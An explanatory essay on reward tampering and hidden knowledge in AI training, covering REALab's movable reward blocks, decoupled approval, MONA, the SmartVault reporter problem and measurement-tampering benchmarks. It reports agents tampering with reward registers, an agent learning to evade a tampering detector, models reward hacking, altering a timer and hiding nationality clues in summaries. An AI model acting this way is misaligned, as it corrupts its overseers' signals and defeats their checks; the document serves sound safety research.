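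The simplest policy-gradient method shows what he means. After an action *a* in situation *s*, training changes the network's weights φ by

Δφ = λ *r* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where *r* is the reward, λ sets the step size, and ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction that makes the action more probable. The reward only multiplies the size of the step. The policy receives *s* as its input and may never receive *r*. If the agent never holds up a card in training, this formula never applies to that action, so no reward reinforces it.

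Training selects equally for everything that always comes with reward. The tie between the game's state and its record therefore weakens the common reply that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that seek it.

On Hear This Idea, Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well from the first few attempts, it has to find out what each game rewards, so it needs some observation, such as the score, that it treats as evidence about its goal. That observation has a physical source, which a capable agent could interfere with. Cohen doesn't mind if people call the observation something other than "reward".

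He also doubts that an agent could earn reward far better than any person without trying to. Where others say a chess program "just wants to win", he would say it believes reward comes from winning. He sees no disagreement about the program itself, but prefers his wording because it makes clear that this outcome requires a huge inductive bias in favour of one hypothesis.

The interviewers raised evolution as a counterexample, since it selected people for reproductive success, yet most people don't pursue that directly. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can work only from what has happened. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could train a policy on simulated situations in which the usual signs of success no longer lead to reward. This is a good reason to expect some algorithms to favour reward-seeking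 more than evolution did, but only if they simulate the relevant situations.

### Which learners each argument covers

Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of learner is clear.

| Learner | How it meets reward | Argument that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Network with fixed weights after training, such as the CoinRun agent | Reward changes its weights and then stops | Turner's |
| Planner that infers its goal from rewards it observes | Reward is evidence about what to do next | Cohen's, if his assumptions hold |
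| System that keeps learning while in use | Reward changes its weights and may also inform its plans | Parts of both |

*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, makes a similar distinction. If training stops before deployment, the system only chooses actions from then on. In a continual learner, as in people, learning from feedback and choosing actions happen at the same time. Cohen makes a related point about goal misgeneralization. An agent that still saw its reward could try the old location, observe that it earned nothing, and revise its beliefs. The agents in some of those experiments may not have had this evidence.

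Language models are a harder case because they learn from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have a concept of reward that training can strengthen. Turner says he overlooked this in 2022, and in a 2025 post he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he once did. He still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate fits his prediction, but the model could also have refrained because it expected no benefit or did not think of tampering.

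Turner distinguishes pursuit of the reward number from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to meet the stated requirements. For example, a model might write the expected answers into a program so that the program passes its tests. If a model instead overwrites its reward with the largest possible number, it is tampering. Turner thinks nearly everything people called reward hacking in 2025 was specification gaming.

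MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces measurements that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published in 2025. Reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when the model was asked not to cheat, 70% when it was asked not to reward hack, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The figures suggest that the models' behaviour followed the check more closely than the designer's intention, but they don't show whether a model would fail the check to get a higher number in memory.

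Replies to Turner's post disagree about how much this last distinction matters. One commenter thinks that models such as OpenAI's o3 try to solve "the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, but does not expect o3 to short-circuit the reward itself. Another says that a deployed model may have no reward signal to overwrite, and a third replies that systems that keep learning probably will. Someone mentions a model that was asked to make a function run faster and altered the timer to return zero. Another commenter suggests asking where on the causal chain the model intervened, and counts the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera. In terms of the box example, the model changed an early link in the chain, and the false value passed through the later links to the reward.

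Turner proposes a test of his prediction. A system trained by standard methods, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it to maximize reward, would repeatedly choose between completing a task and getting more reward without completing it. The result would count against his prediction if the system took the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Researchers would have to keep these choices out of training. If they rewarded the system for completing the task, the stored reward would again agree with the task, and if they let it keep reward it had tampered with, they would be training it to tamper.

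## REALab: reward stored in blocks that the agent can push

In 2020, DeepMind built a simulated world with a structure similar to Cohen's thought experiment about a box and camera. An agent walks around a three-dimensional room and collects apples. It receives its reward only as the distance between two blocks in the same room, and it can push, carry or throw those blocks.

Most simulators pass the reward directly to the learning algorithm, so the agent can't alter it along the way. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform that instead stores reward in blocks the agent can push. The simulator still computes the true reward, which the researchers use to evaluate agents, but an agent that learns from the blocks never receives it.

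### How two blocks store a number

Each register has a base block and an offset block, and only their positions along one axis matter. Let *b*₀ be the base block's original position, *b* its current position and *o* the offset block's position.

- To write a number *d*, the software moves the offset block to *o* = *b*₀ + *d*.
- To read the register, the software computes *o* − *b*.

If the agent doesn't move the base block, *b* equals *b*₀ and the reading equals *d*. But writing uses the base block's original position while reading uses its current one, so pushing one block has a different effect from pushing the other. Suppose the base block starts at 2 and the software writes a reward of 1 at every step.

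| Event | Base block | Offset block | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software writes 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The agent pushes the offset block 5 units to the right | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The software writes 1 again | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The agent pushes the base block 5 units to the left | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| The software writes 1 again | −3 | 3 | 6 |

Moving the offset block corrupts one reading, because the next write puts the block back. Writing never moves the base block, so moving it corrupts every later reading.

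The software that supplies the reward reads the agent's score from one register, subtracts the previous score, and writes the difference to another register. The agent can tamper with either. If each register consists of two blocks, moving the base block of the reward register by 5 adds 5 to the reward at every step. Moving the base block of the score register by 5 changes the reward only once, because all later scores contain the same error and the subtraction cancels it.

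### The corruption function

The platform allows several kinds of feedback, including rewards, demonstrations and judgements of possible actions. In state *s*, the agent asks a question *k*, and the software's true answer is δ(*s*, *k*). The agent then acts, which leads to a new state *s*′, and receives

*d̃* = *c*(*s*′, *k*, δ(*s*, *k*)).

The corruption function *c* turns the true answer into the one the agent observes. As long as the register works normally, the observed answer *d̃* equals the true answer δ(*s*, *k*). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the "question" is the action the agent just took, and the answer is the reward for it.

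Everitt and colleagues had used a similar function for rewards only. In REALab, nobody has to specify *c*, because it follows from the simulated physics of the blocks.

### Small apples, a large apple and two blocks

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. If the agent stands on a sensor, a door opens to another room with a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first and then the large one.

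The researchers compared four main kinds of agent:

- A standard agent learned from the reward in the register.
- A true-reward agent received the reward directly, although the blocks were still in the room.
- An approval agent learned from judgements of its actions, which it read from a register.
- A decoupled approval agent also learned from judgements in a register, but each judgement concerned an action drawn separately from the one it took.

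An approval score already accounts for an action's later consequences, so the approval agents maximized the score at each step and ignored future scores. The researchers trained some with a policy-gradient method and others with Q-learning, in which the agent estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest value.

Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, which took eight hours, but the standard agents trained for 24 hours. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. They tested each trained agent over 5,000 episodes and generally averaged the results of two training runs with different random seeds.

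| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| True reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| True reward, with a tampering detector | 2% | 14.4 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

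The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The rewards it observed were about 300 times as large as those in the version with true reward, which made its training unstable. Its tampering rate varied by 20% across three runs, so the difference between 78% and 84% in the table may be due to chance.

The true-reward agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental collisions. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from a failure to keep the register working. They recommend comparing an agent's tampering and performance with a baseline agent's. The true-reward agent can serve as that baseline here.

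Approval agents without decoupling usually collected apples, but they picked up a register when their route took them next to one, because this raised the next score they observed. They didn't go out of their way to reach a register, since they gave no weight to scores beyond the next one.

### How training broke the tie

Until an agent touches a block, the register matches the apples collected. Agents that explore a room full of movable objects soon disturb the blocks, and the two then differ. In those episodes, the standard agent was rewarded according to the register. Moving a block could earn far more than collecting an apple, so training reinforced moving blocks.

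The true-reward agent also had episodes in which the register and the apples disagreed. It earned nothing for moving a block and lost time it could have spent collecting apples. Both agents therefore had evidence that separated the two objectives, but they were rewarded for opposite ones. The difference between 78% and 6% reflects the effect of that evidence, so it does not show which objective an agent would learn if the register and the apples always agreed.

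Kumar and colleagues accidentally came close to tied training. In several experiments, they had placed the registers too far from the apples, and the agents did not explore enough to discover that they could tamper with them, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. An agent trained with distant registers would be a better subject for a test of tied data, if researchers later put a register within its reach. The agent would first have to learn, without reward, what moving a block does, as in the proposed Pong experiment.

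### The tampering detector

Uesato and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive to tamper. They trained a neural network on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour to estimate the probability of tampering, then subtracted a penalty based on that estimate from the agent's reward. The episode ended if the estimate rose above 0.5.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on a standard agent it had not been trained on. But an agent that trained with the detector eventually learned to evade it. This agent tampered in 46% of episodes without causing the detector to end the episode.

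The detector's output is also a record of whether the agent has tampered. This record matched the facts in the earlier test, but the agent's reward now depended on making the two disagree. Adding the same detector to the true-reward agent reduced tampering from 6% to 2%, probably because that agent had nothing to gain by evading it.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that designers could use a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. This would work better with a detector that wasn't used in training, since an agent trained against a detector may look safe only because it has learned to avoid detection.

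### Judging an action the agent did not take

A supervisor could prevent an action from corrupting its own score by judging each proposed action before the agent carries it out. This would be slow, because the agent would have to wait for every answer. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without the wait. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action *a* from its policy π and, independently, draws a second action *k* from the same policy.
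2. It carries out *a*, which leads to the state *s*′ and may move a register.
3. The supervisor judges how good *k* would have been in the original state *s*.
4. The agent reads this score from the register, and training changes the probability of *k* rather than *a*.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, whichever action the supervisor judged. Write *e*(*s*′) for that amount. The corruption function is then

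*c*(*s*′, *k*, *d*) = *d* + *e*(*s*′).

As before, let φ be the network's weights and λ the step size. The policy-gradient update is

Δφ = λ [δ(*s*, *k*) + *e*(*s*′)] ∇ log π(*k* | *s*).

Its average, or expected value, has two parts:

E[Δφ] = λ E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + λ E[*e*(*s*′)] × E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)].

The second part is a product of two separate averages because *e*(*s*′) depends on the action taken, *a*, and the agent drew *a* and *k* independently. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1:

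E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = Σ_k π(*k* | *s*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) = Σ_k ∇π(*k* | *s*) = ∇1 = 0.

That leaves only the first part, which is the expected update for an agent whose scores nobody can corrupt. Without decoupling, *k* and *a* are the same action. The amount *e*(*s*′) then depends on the action whose probability is changing, so the second part no longer splits into two averages and generally doesn't cancel.

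### A two-action example

In a small example by Uesato and colleagues, the supervisor gives one action a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, but taking the second action adds 10 to whatever score the agent observes. Call the two actions "apple" and "push". Suppose the policy chooses each half the time, and one weight controls the choice. A larger weight makes "apple" more likely, so ∇ log π is 0.5 for "apple" and −0.5 for "push". With a step size of 1, the four equally likely combinations give these updates:

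| Action taken | Action judged | Score observed | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Apple | Push | 0 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 |
| Push | Apple | 11 | 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Push | Push | 10 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 |

The average change is (0.5 + 0 + 5.5 − 5) / 4 = 0.25, which makes "apple" more likely. With no corruption, the average is also 0.25. Without decoupling, only the first and last rows can occur, and the average is (0.5 − 5) / 2 = −2.25, which makes "push" more likely.

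The corruption cancels only on average. A single update can be as large as 5.5 in one direction or 5 in the other, so the agent needs many updates before an average of 0.25 has a reliable effect.

The researchers ran this example 100 times with each method, using different starting values. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, while the version without decoupling did so in none. They also tested policy-gradient agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval scores. Decoupled approval succeeded in all 1,000 environments and ordinary approval in 35%.

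Q-learning needs a further correction. The two actions are independent at any given step, but both come from a policy that changes over time. In periods when the policy prefers "push", the agent is more likely both to take that action and to ask about it, so questions about "push" coincide with inflated scores more often than questions about "apple" do. The correction makes an update larger when the policy was unlikely to choose the action being judged. With the correction, Q-learning preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without it. In Unlock Door, leaving out the correction raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%.

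Decoupled approval doesn't prevent the register from disagreeing with the apples. The agent may still move a block and see a very high score, but on average this no longer reinforces moving blocks, nor does it discourage it. In Unlock Door, the supervisor's scores took no account of tampering, so the researchers could at best expect the agent to tamper about as often as the true-reward agent. The policy-gradient version matched that agent's rate of 6%, but the Q-learning version stayed at 12%, perhaps because the correction works less well in a neural network.

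### When the corruption does not cancel

The proof fails if tampering raises the score for some questions more than others. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. In the two-action example, suppose taking "push" adds 10 only when the supervisor is asked about "push". The observed score in the third row falls from 11 to 1, and the average change becomes (0.5 + 0 + 0.5 − 5) / 4 = −1, so training now favours "push".

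Decoupling can still help if tampering is rare. Let *q* be the probability of "push". The average change in the weight is then

*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − 10*q*),

which favours "apple" whenever *q* is below 10%. The agent sees the inflated score only if it draws "push" twice, once to carry out and once to ask about, and the probability of that is *q*². Without decoupling, the average is −9*q*(1 − *q*), so training favours "push" however rare it is at the start. Uesato and colleagues suspect that this kind of argument could extend their guarantee to weaker assumptions, but they did not prove it.

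Their assumption doesn't hold exactly even in REALab. Moving a block a fixed distance adds the same amount to any score, but if the agent puts the offset block in a fixed place after the software has written to the register, the reading no longer depends on the score. Everitt and colleagues had already shown that learning can be impossible when corruption can take any form.

A constant error can also do more damage to feedback that gives an action's number than to approval scores, whose order it leaves unchanged. Some agents in REALab learned by imitation from a register that contained the number of the action a demonstrator would take. Adding 2 to that number makes it refer to a different action. These agents earned about a half or a quarter of the return they had earned when they received the demonstrations directly.

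A more serious limitation is that the approval scores came from the true-reward agent's network, which had learned to estimate the value of each action from rewards that no agent could corrupt. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn from good judgements delivered through a register it can move, but not how to get such judgements when nobody has a secure measure of success. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that the agent never took, without seeing their results.

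Better judgements may sometimes make decoupling unnecessary. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones. The network that supplied the scores had been trained with a penalty for tampering. Approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes without decoupling and in 1% to 3% with it, compared with 68% for the standard agent. The penalty required access to both the true and the observed reward, which designers may not have outside a simulation.

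### Later work on approval

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later described decoupled approval as comparing an action with a baseline drawn from the same policy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguishes feedback on individual steps from feedback on final results, and calls decoupling "a particularly pure version" of step-level feedback. If a user rates each action separately, an action that changes the user's future preferences gets no reward from the higher ratings that follow.

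Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

*r*_MONA = *r*_I + *r*_A,

where *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

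One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes for 2 points. The second box increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

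Agents whose training counted rewards far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The fully myopic MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer did not consider it useful. The approval scores came from a policy that already performed the task as intended. When the researchers added random errors to these scores, an agent sometimes had to look a few steps further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, some planning distance still gave good performance without reward hacking.

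MONA and decoupling address different opportunities to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the judgement of its current action. The approval agents in REALab, which were also myopic, are an example: they did not seek out a register, but they used one that was within reach. Decoupling reduced this kind of tampering, as long as the corruption did not depend too strongly on the question.

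The overseer's judgement also has to be independent of what happens next. In another test, a language model summarised loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. Ordinary training taught the model to put hidden clues to nationality in its summaries, and MONA prevented this. In a further experiment, a separate, frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the researchers used the resulting score to judge the summary. The model in training learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Using a separate model was not enough because the approval still rewarded whatever led to a high score.

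Under this restriction, an overseer can't reward a good plan that nobody would recognize as good beforehand, such as move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, agents with ordinary training exploited the blocked camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then trained two classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval score.

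The best agent with learned approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to hack it, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that the learned overseer is safe. Longer training would be a stronger test, because REALab's tampering detector also worked well until an agent had trained against it long enough.

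## A guarded diamond: sensor readings that always matched the facts

The supervisor in REALab could give reliable scores. A human supervisor often has only indirect evidence, such as pictures from a camera, and may want to ask an AI system what really happened. Training a system to answer truthfully raises a similar problem when the sensor readings in the training data always match the facts.

### The SmartVault and its two networks

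*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from theft. An AI system operates the building's many devices. One network, the *predictor*, takes the current camera picture and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge how good the predicted video looks, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos look good.

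Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and makes the camera show a diamond anyway. People would rate the two predicted videos equally. But to get the second video right, the predictor almost certainly had to work out that someone would tamper with the camera. *Latent knowledge* is information like this, which a network uses internally but doesn't output.

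To extract this information, the researchers add a second network, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand. So the simplest plan is to let a weak AI operate the vault, train the reporter on cases where people are confident, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

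### Two reporters that give the same answers

This training could produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and translates this into an answer.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

Let *y* be the fact about the diamond and *h* the conclusion a person would reach. The training label is *h*, and *h* = *y* in every training case. If the predictor is right about the diamond, the translator answers *y* and the simulator answers *h*, so both match every label and have the same *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces.

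| | A person concludes it is there | A person concludes it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond is there | Both answer yes | Translator yes, simulator no; never in training |
| Diamond is gone | Translator no, simulator yes; never in training | Both answer no |

The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera in an obvious way. Those cases count against a reporter that merely describes the picture, but they don't distinguish the human simulator from the translator, because a person would also notice the tampering. The label is itself a record, and the human simulator matches it by definition. Predictable labelling mistakes would even favour the simulator. If people got 10 of 1,000 labels wrong in a way that a network could learn, the simulator could match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990.

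The diamond corresponds to the board in the chess example, and the person's conclusion corresponds to the register. But the reporter only answers questions, so it cannot tamper with anything. The danger comes from the vault system, which would use the answers to choose its actions. If the reporter is a human simulator, it will give good answers about plans that fool people, and the system's search may select those plans.

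The record is also harder to compute in the diamond case than in chess. A chess network can read a register, but the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Inductive bias might therefore favour the facts here, and several of the report's proposals are meant to strengthen that bias.

### Harder training cases

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by playing two roles. A builder suggests a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. One plausible situation is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that would work however capable the AI becomes. These counterexamples don't show how often a method would fail.

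They assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables connected by arrows showing which depend on which. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location. The predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, so the translator has to convert one description into the other.

Three proposals add training cases that an ordinary observer would misjudge:

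1. **A human operator tries to fool the observer, then labels the case.** Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the attack, so a reporter that simulates this observer will get the answer wrong. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person could check all hundred and get it right. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.
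2. **AI assistants teach people more about the world.** The operator can then set up and label cases that depend on new science. But gradient descent may acquire some knowledge far more cheaply than any process that people can follow. Teaching people everything the vault system has learned might take much more computation than training the system did, so some attacks would remain beyond them.
3. **People adopt the most accurate Bayes net that a search can find.** This avoids the cost of rediscovering the knowledge through science. But the most accurate net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and a person using it might not know how to label anything except the observations themselves.

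The first two proposals do break the original tie, but a better-informed human simulator can match the new labels.

### Penalties on the human simulator

Under the remaining proposals, the two reporters still give the same answers in training. These proposals add a penalty to the loss so that training is more likely to produce the reporter with the smaller penalty.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
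|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's net is very large, translating it may be more complex than simulating a person |
| Computation time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap in the training cases |
| Dependence on variables computed late | The translator can answer before the predictor has worked out the video | What people will believe may be settled before the facts are |
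| Working with many different predictors | The translator fits one predictor's variables, while the simulator needs only the video | The simulator can check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The translator's answers all come from one model of the world | The simulator may learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

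The third counterexample involves a robber who first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After that, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty may favour the wrong reporter.

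The penalty on computation time looks more promising. The researchers could not rule out that some set of training cases would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage. Their opinions differed, but Christiano put the chance of finding a method that works in the worst case at about 50%.

Some entries in a later prize competition tried to tell the two reporters apart by using extra tasks in which the aim was to predict people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a human simulator whose computation is so scrambled that it does badly on those tasks. Unscrambling it could be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

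### A benchmark with several sensors

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, made the problem into an experiment at Redwood Research. Each example in their four datasets consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a fact that the measurements are supposed to establish. The examples fall into two sets:

- In the *trusted set*, the cases are simple and every measurement matches the fact.
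- In the *untrusted set*, the cases are harder and the measurements may be wrong. Detection methods see the measurements but not the facts, which the researchers keep for evaluation.

An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the fact is true and a *fake positive* if the fact is false.

The diamond dataset contains short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a list that initially holds a diamond. Three measurements record the highest shine and hardness in the list and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but an equally hard rock remains, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. The researchers wrote these actions themselves instead of training an AI to cheat.

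In the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive an auditor. The fact is whether the money is really in the account, and the measurements are what the auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank, and looking at the transactions. GPT-4 supplied both the fact and the measurements. In the third dataset, the fact is whether a text meets a condition that would trigger certain changes to it, when other conditions can trigger similar changes. In the fourth, the fact is whether a program is correct, and the measurements are its test results.

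The table's last column gives the AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements will be positive. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Predicting the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 25,000 | 20% | 8% | 0.93 |
| Stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 0.91 |
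| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 0.75 |
| Program correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 0.80 |

The researchers judged detection by a different AUROC, the probability that a real positive scores higher than a fake one. A method that only repeated the measurements would score 0.5, because every measurement is positive in both groups.

### What the untrusted set adds

In the 5,000 trusted diamond examples, the measurements are all positive exactly when the diamond is there. A network that predicts whether the measurements are all positive therefore has the same loss as one that predicts whether the diamond is there, and adding another million trusted examples would not change this.

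The 20,000 untrusted examples include 2,000 fake positives, in which *m* = 1 and *y* = 0. The two networks would give different answers on these, but the only available label is *m*. Training on that label would penalize the truthful network on each fake positive and so favour the network that predicts the sensor readings.

Another 3,000 untrusted examples are more useful because their measurements contradict one another. This indicates tampering that only partly succeeded, and nobody needs to know the fact to notice it. The method called *probing for evidence of tampering* has two stages:

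1. Train a network to predict the measurements.
2. Fit a linear probe to its activations that distinguishes the contradictory examples from the trusted ones.

The researchers hope the same probe also responds when tampering succeeds completely. Because the probe detects tampering rather than the diamond's presence, it may also flag cases where someone has faked a reading but the diamond is still there. The researchers left such cases out of the diamond evaluation.

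They compared several other methods:

- Two simple baselines train a network to predict the measurements, one on the trusted set alone and the other on both sets.
- A trusted probe takes the network that has learned to predict measurements in both sets and fits a new probe using only trusted examples.
- Dirtiness probing distinguishes trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake ones look stranger than real ones.
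- Probing after concept erasure first removes from the activations the direction that indicates whether all the measurements are positive. It then fits a probe on the trusted set, which has to use other information.
- Exclusion fine-tuning stops training the prediction of *m* on untrusted examples with a negative measurement. The network then has less reason to connect signs of tampering with that prediction.

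For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the true labels. Four methods did much better than the baselines on the diamond programs. The paper's summary table describes their performance as close to that of the probes trained on true labels, but its discussion of the results does not.

Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on text properties. On program correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. In the last two datasets, contradictory measurements often have innocent causes, such as a program that fails only some of its tests, so they are weaker evidence of tampering.

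On the stories, some methods that relied on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, which is worse than guessing: they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. This may be because the trusted stories were short and simple, while the AI in the untrusted ones often earned real money by means that sounded like tampering, such as hacking or forgery. A rule could therefore fit every trusted story and still fail on the untrusted ones.

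The benchmark also didn't test what happens when an AI learns to avoid detection, as an agent in REALab did. An AI that trains against the sensors may produce few of the failed attempts that the best method depends on. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could construct examples of partial tampering, or train a copy of the system with a weaker penalty for contradictory readings in an environment where tampering does less harm.

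They left known tampering out of the trusted set because labelling it would require another measurement, which a capable AI might also tamper with. Including it would still help, because fakes that people built and labelled would separate the diamond's presence from the sensor readings, as the obvious tampering did in the SmartVault, though not from the labellers' beliefs about it.

The approach needs several sensors that are reliable unless someone tampers with them. A commenter on a forum post about *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected that nobody can build such sensors for most of the important tasks. The objection is weaker for a power plant, where engineers can meter the output in several places, than for research whose value may take years to become clear.

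### When the trusted cases are the easy ones

In the program dataset, the trusted functions had at most four lines, and the researchers removed any wrong function that passed even one test. The trusted set was accurate, but it left out the hard cases, where a wrong function passes some tests. A network could therefore learn from it that passing a test means a function is correct, a rule that fails for longer programs.

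In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built this gap into their tests. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and had only Alice-like names. The test examples came from the hardest quarter and used new names of both kinds. The detectors had to recognize when a model was using the faulty rule.

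The best detector on average compared a model's activations with those from trusted examples, and gave extra weight to directions in which the test activations varied unusually widely. It used unlabelled test examples, and detectors with only trusted data did somewhat worse. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral but 0.791 for Llama. On the non-arithmetic tasks with Llama, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. No detector worked well across all the models and tasks.

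The detector often succeeded even when the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer, scoring 0.926 for Mistral in those cases and 0.964 when the answers differed. A detector can therefore use internal activations to distinguish two rules that give the same answer, although this one may have partly relied on recognizing the type of name. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and detection became harder on most tasks when the researchers added more names.

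Easy cases can also differ from hard ones in unintended ways. More than 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector that treated "true" as part of normal behaviour would flag nearly every hard question as suspicious.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of the problem. Let *S* be the set of training distributions. Training is ambiguous between two objectives *U* and *Ũ* if

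best policies for *U* in σ = best policies for *Ũ* in σ, for every σ in *S*.

This condition is slightly weaker than a tie, because the two objectives can give different values and still favour the same policies. Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers it believes and is always right in *S*, but makes mistakes somewhere outside *S*. If the training method doesn't favour any agent that performs optimally in *S* over the others, it may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answers that the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

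One of their examples is a model that labels programs as correct or incorrect. An engineer labels the training programs perfectly, but would miss subtle faults in harder ones. "Predict whether the program is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" are therefore both optimal on the training data. Like the maze theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the result doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the wrong policy. The theorem doesn't rule out a method with a strong enough inductive bias towards honesty, because such a method is not indifferent. It also doesn't cover methods that use a model's activations as well as its answers.

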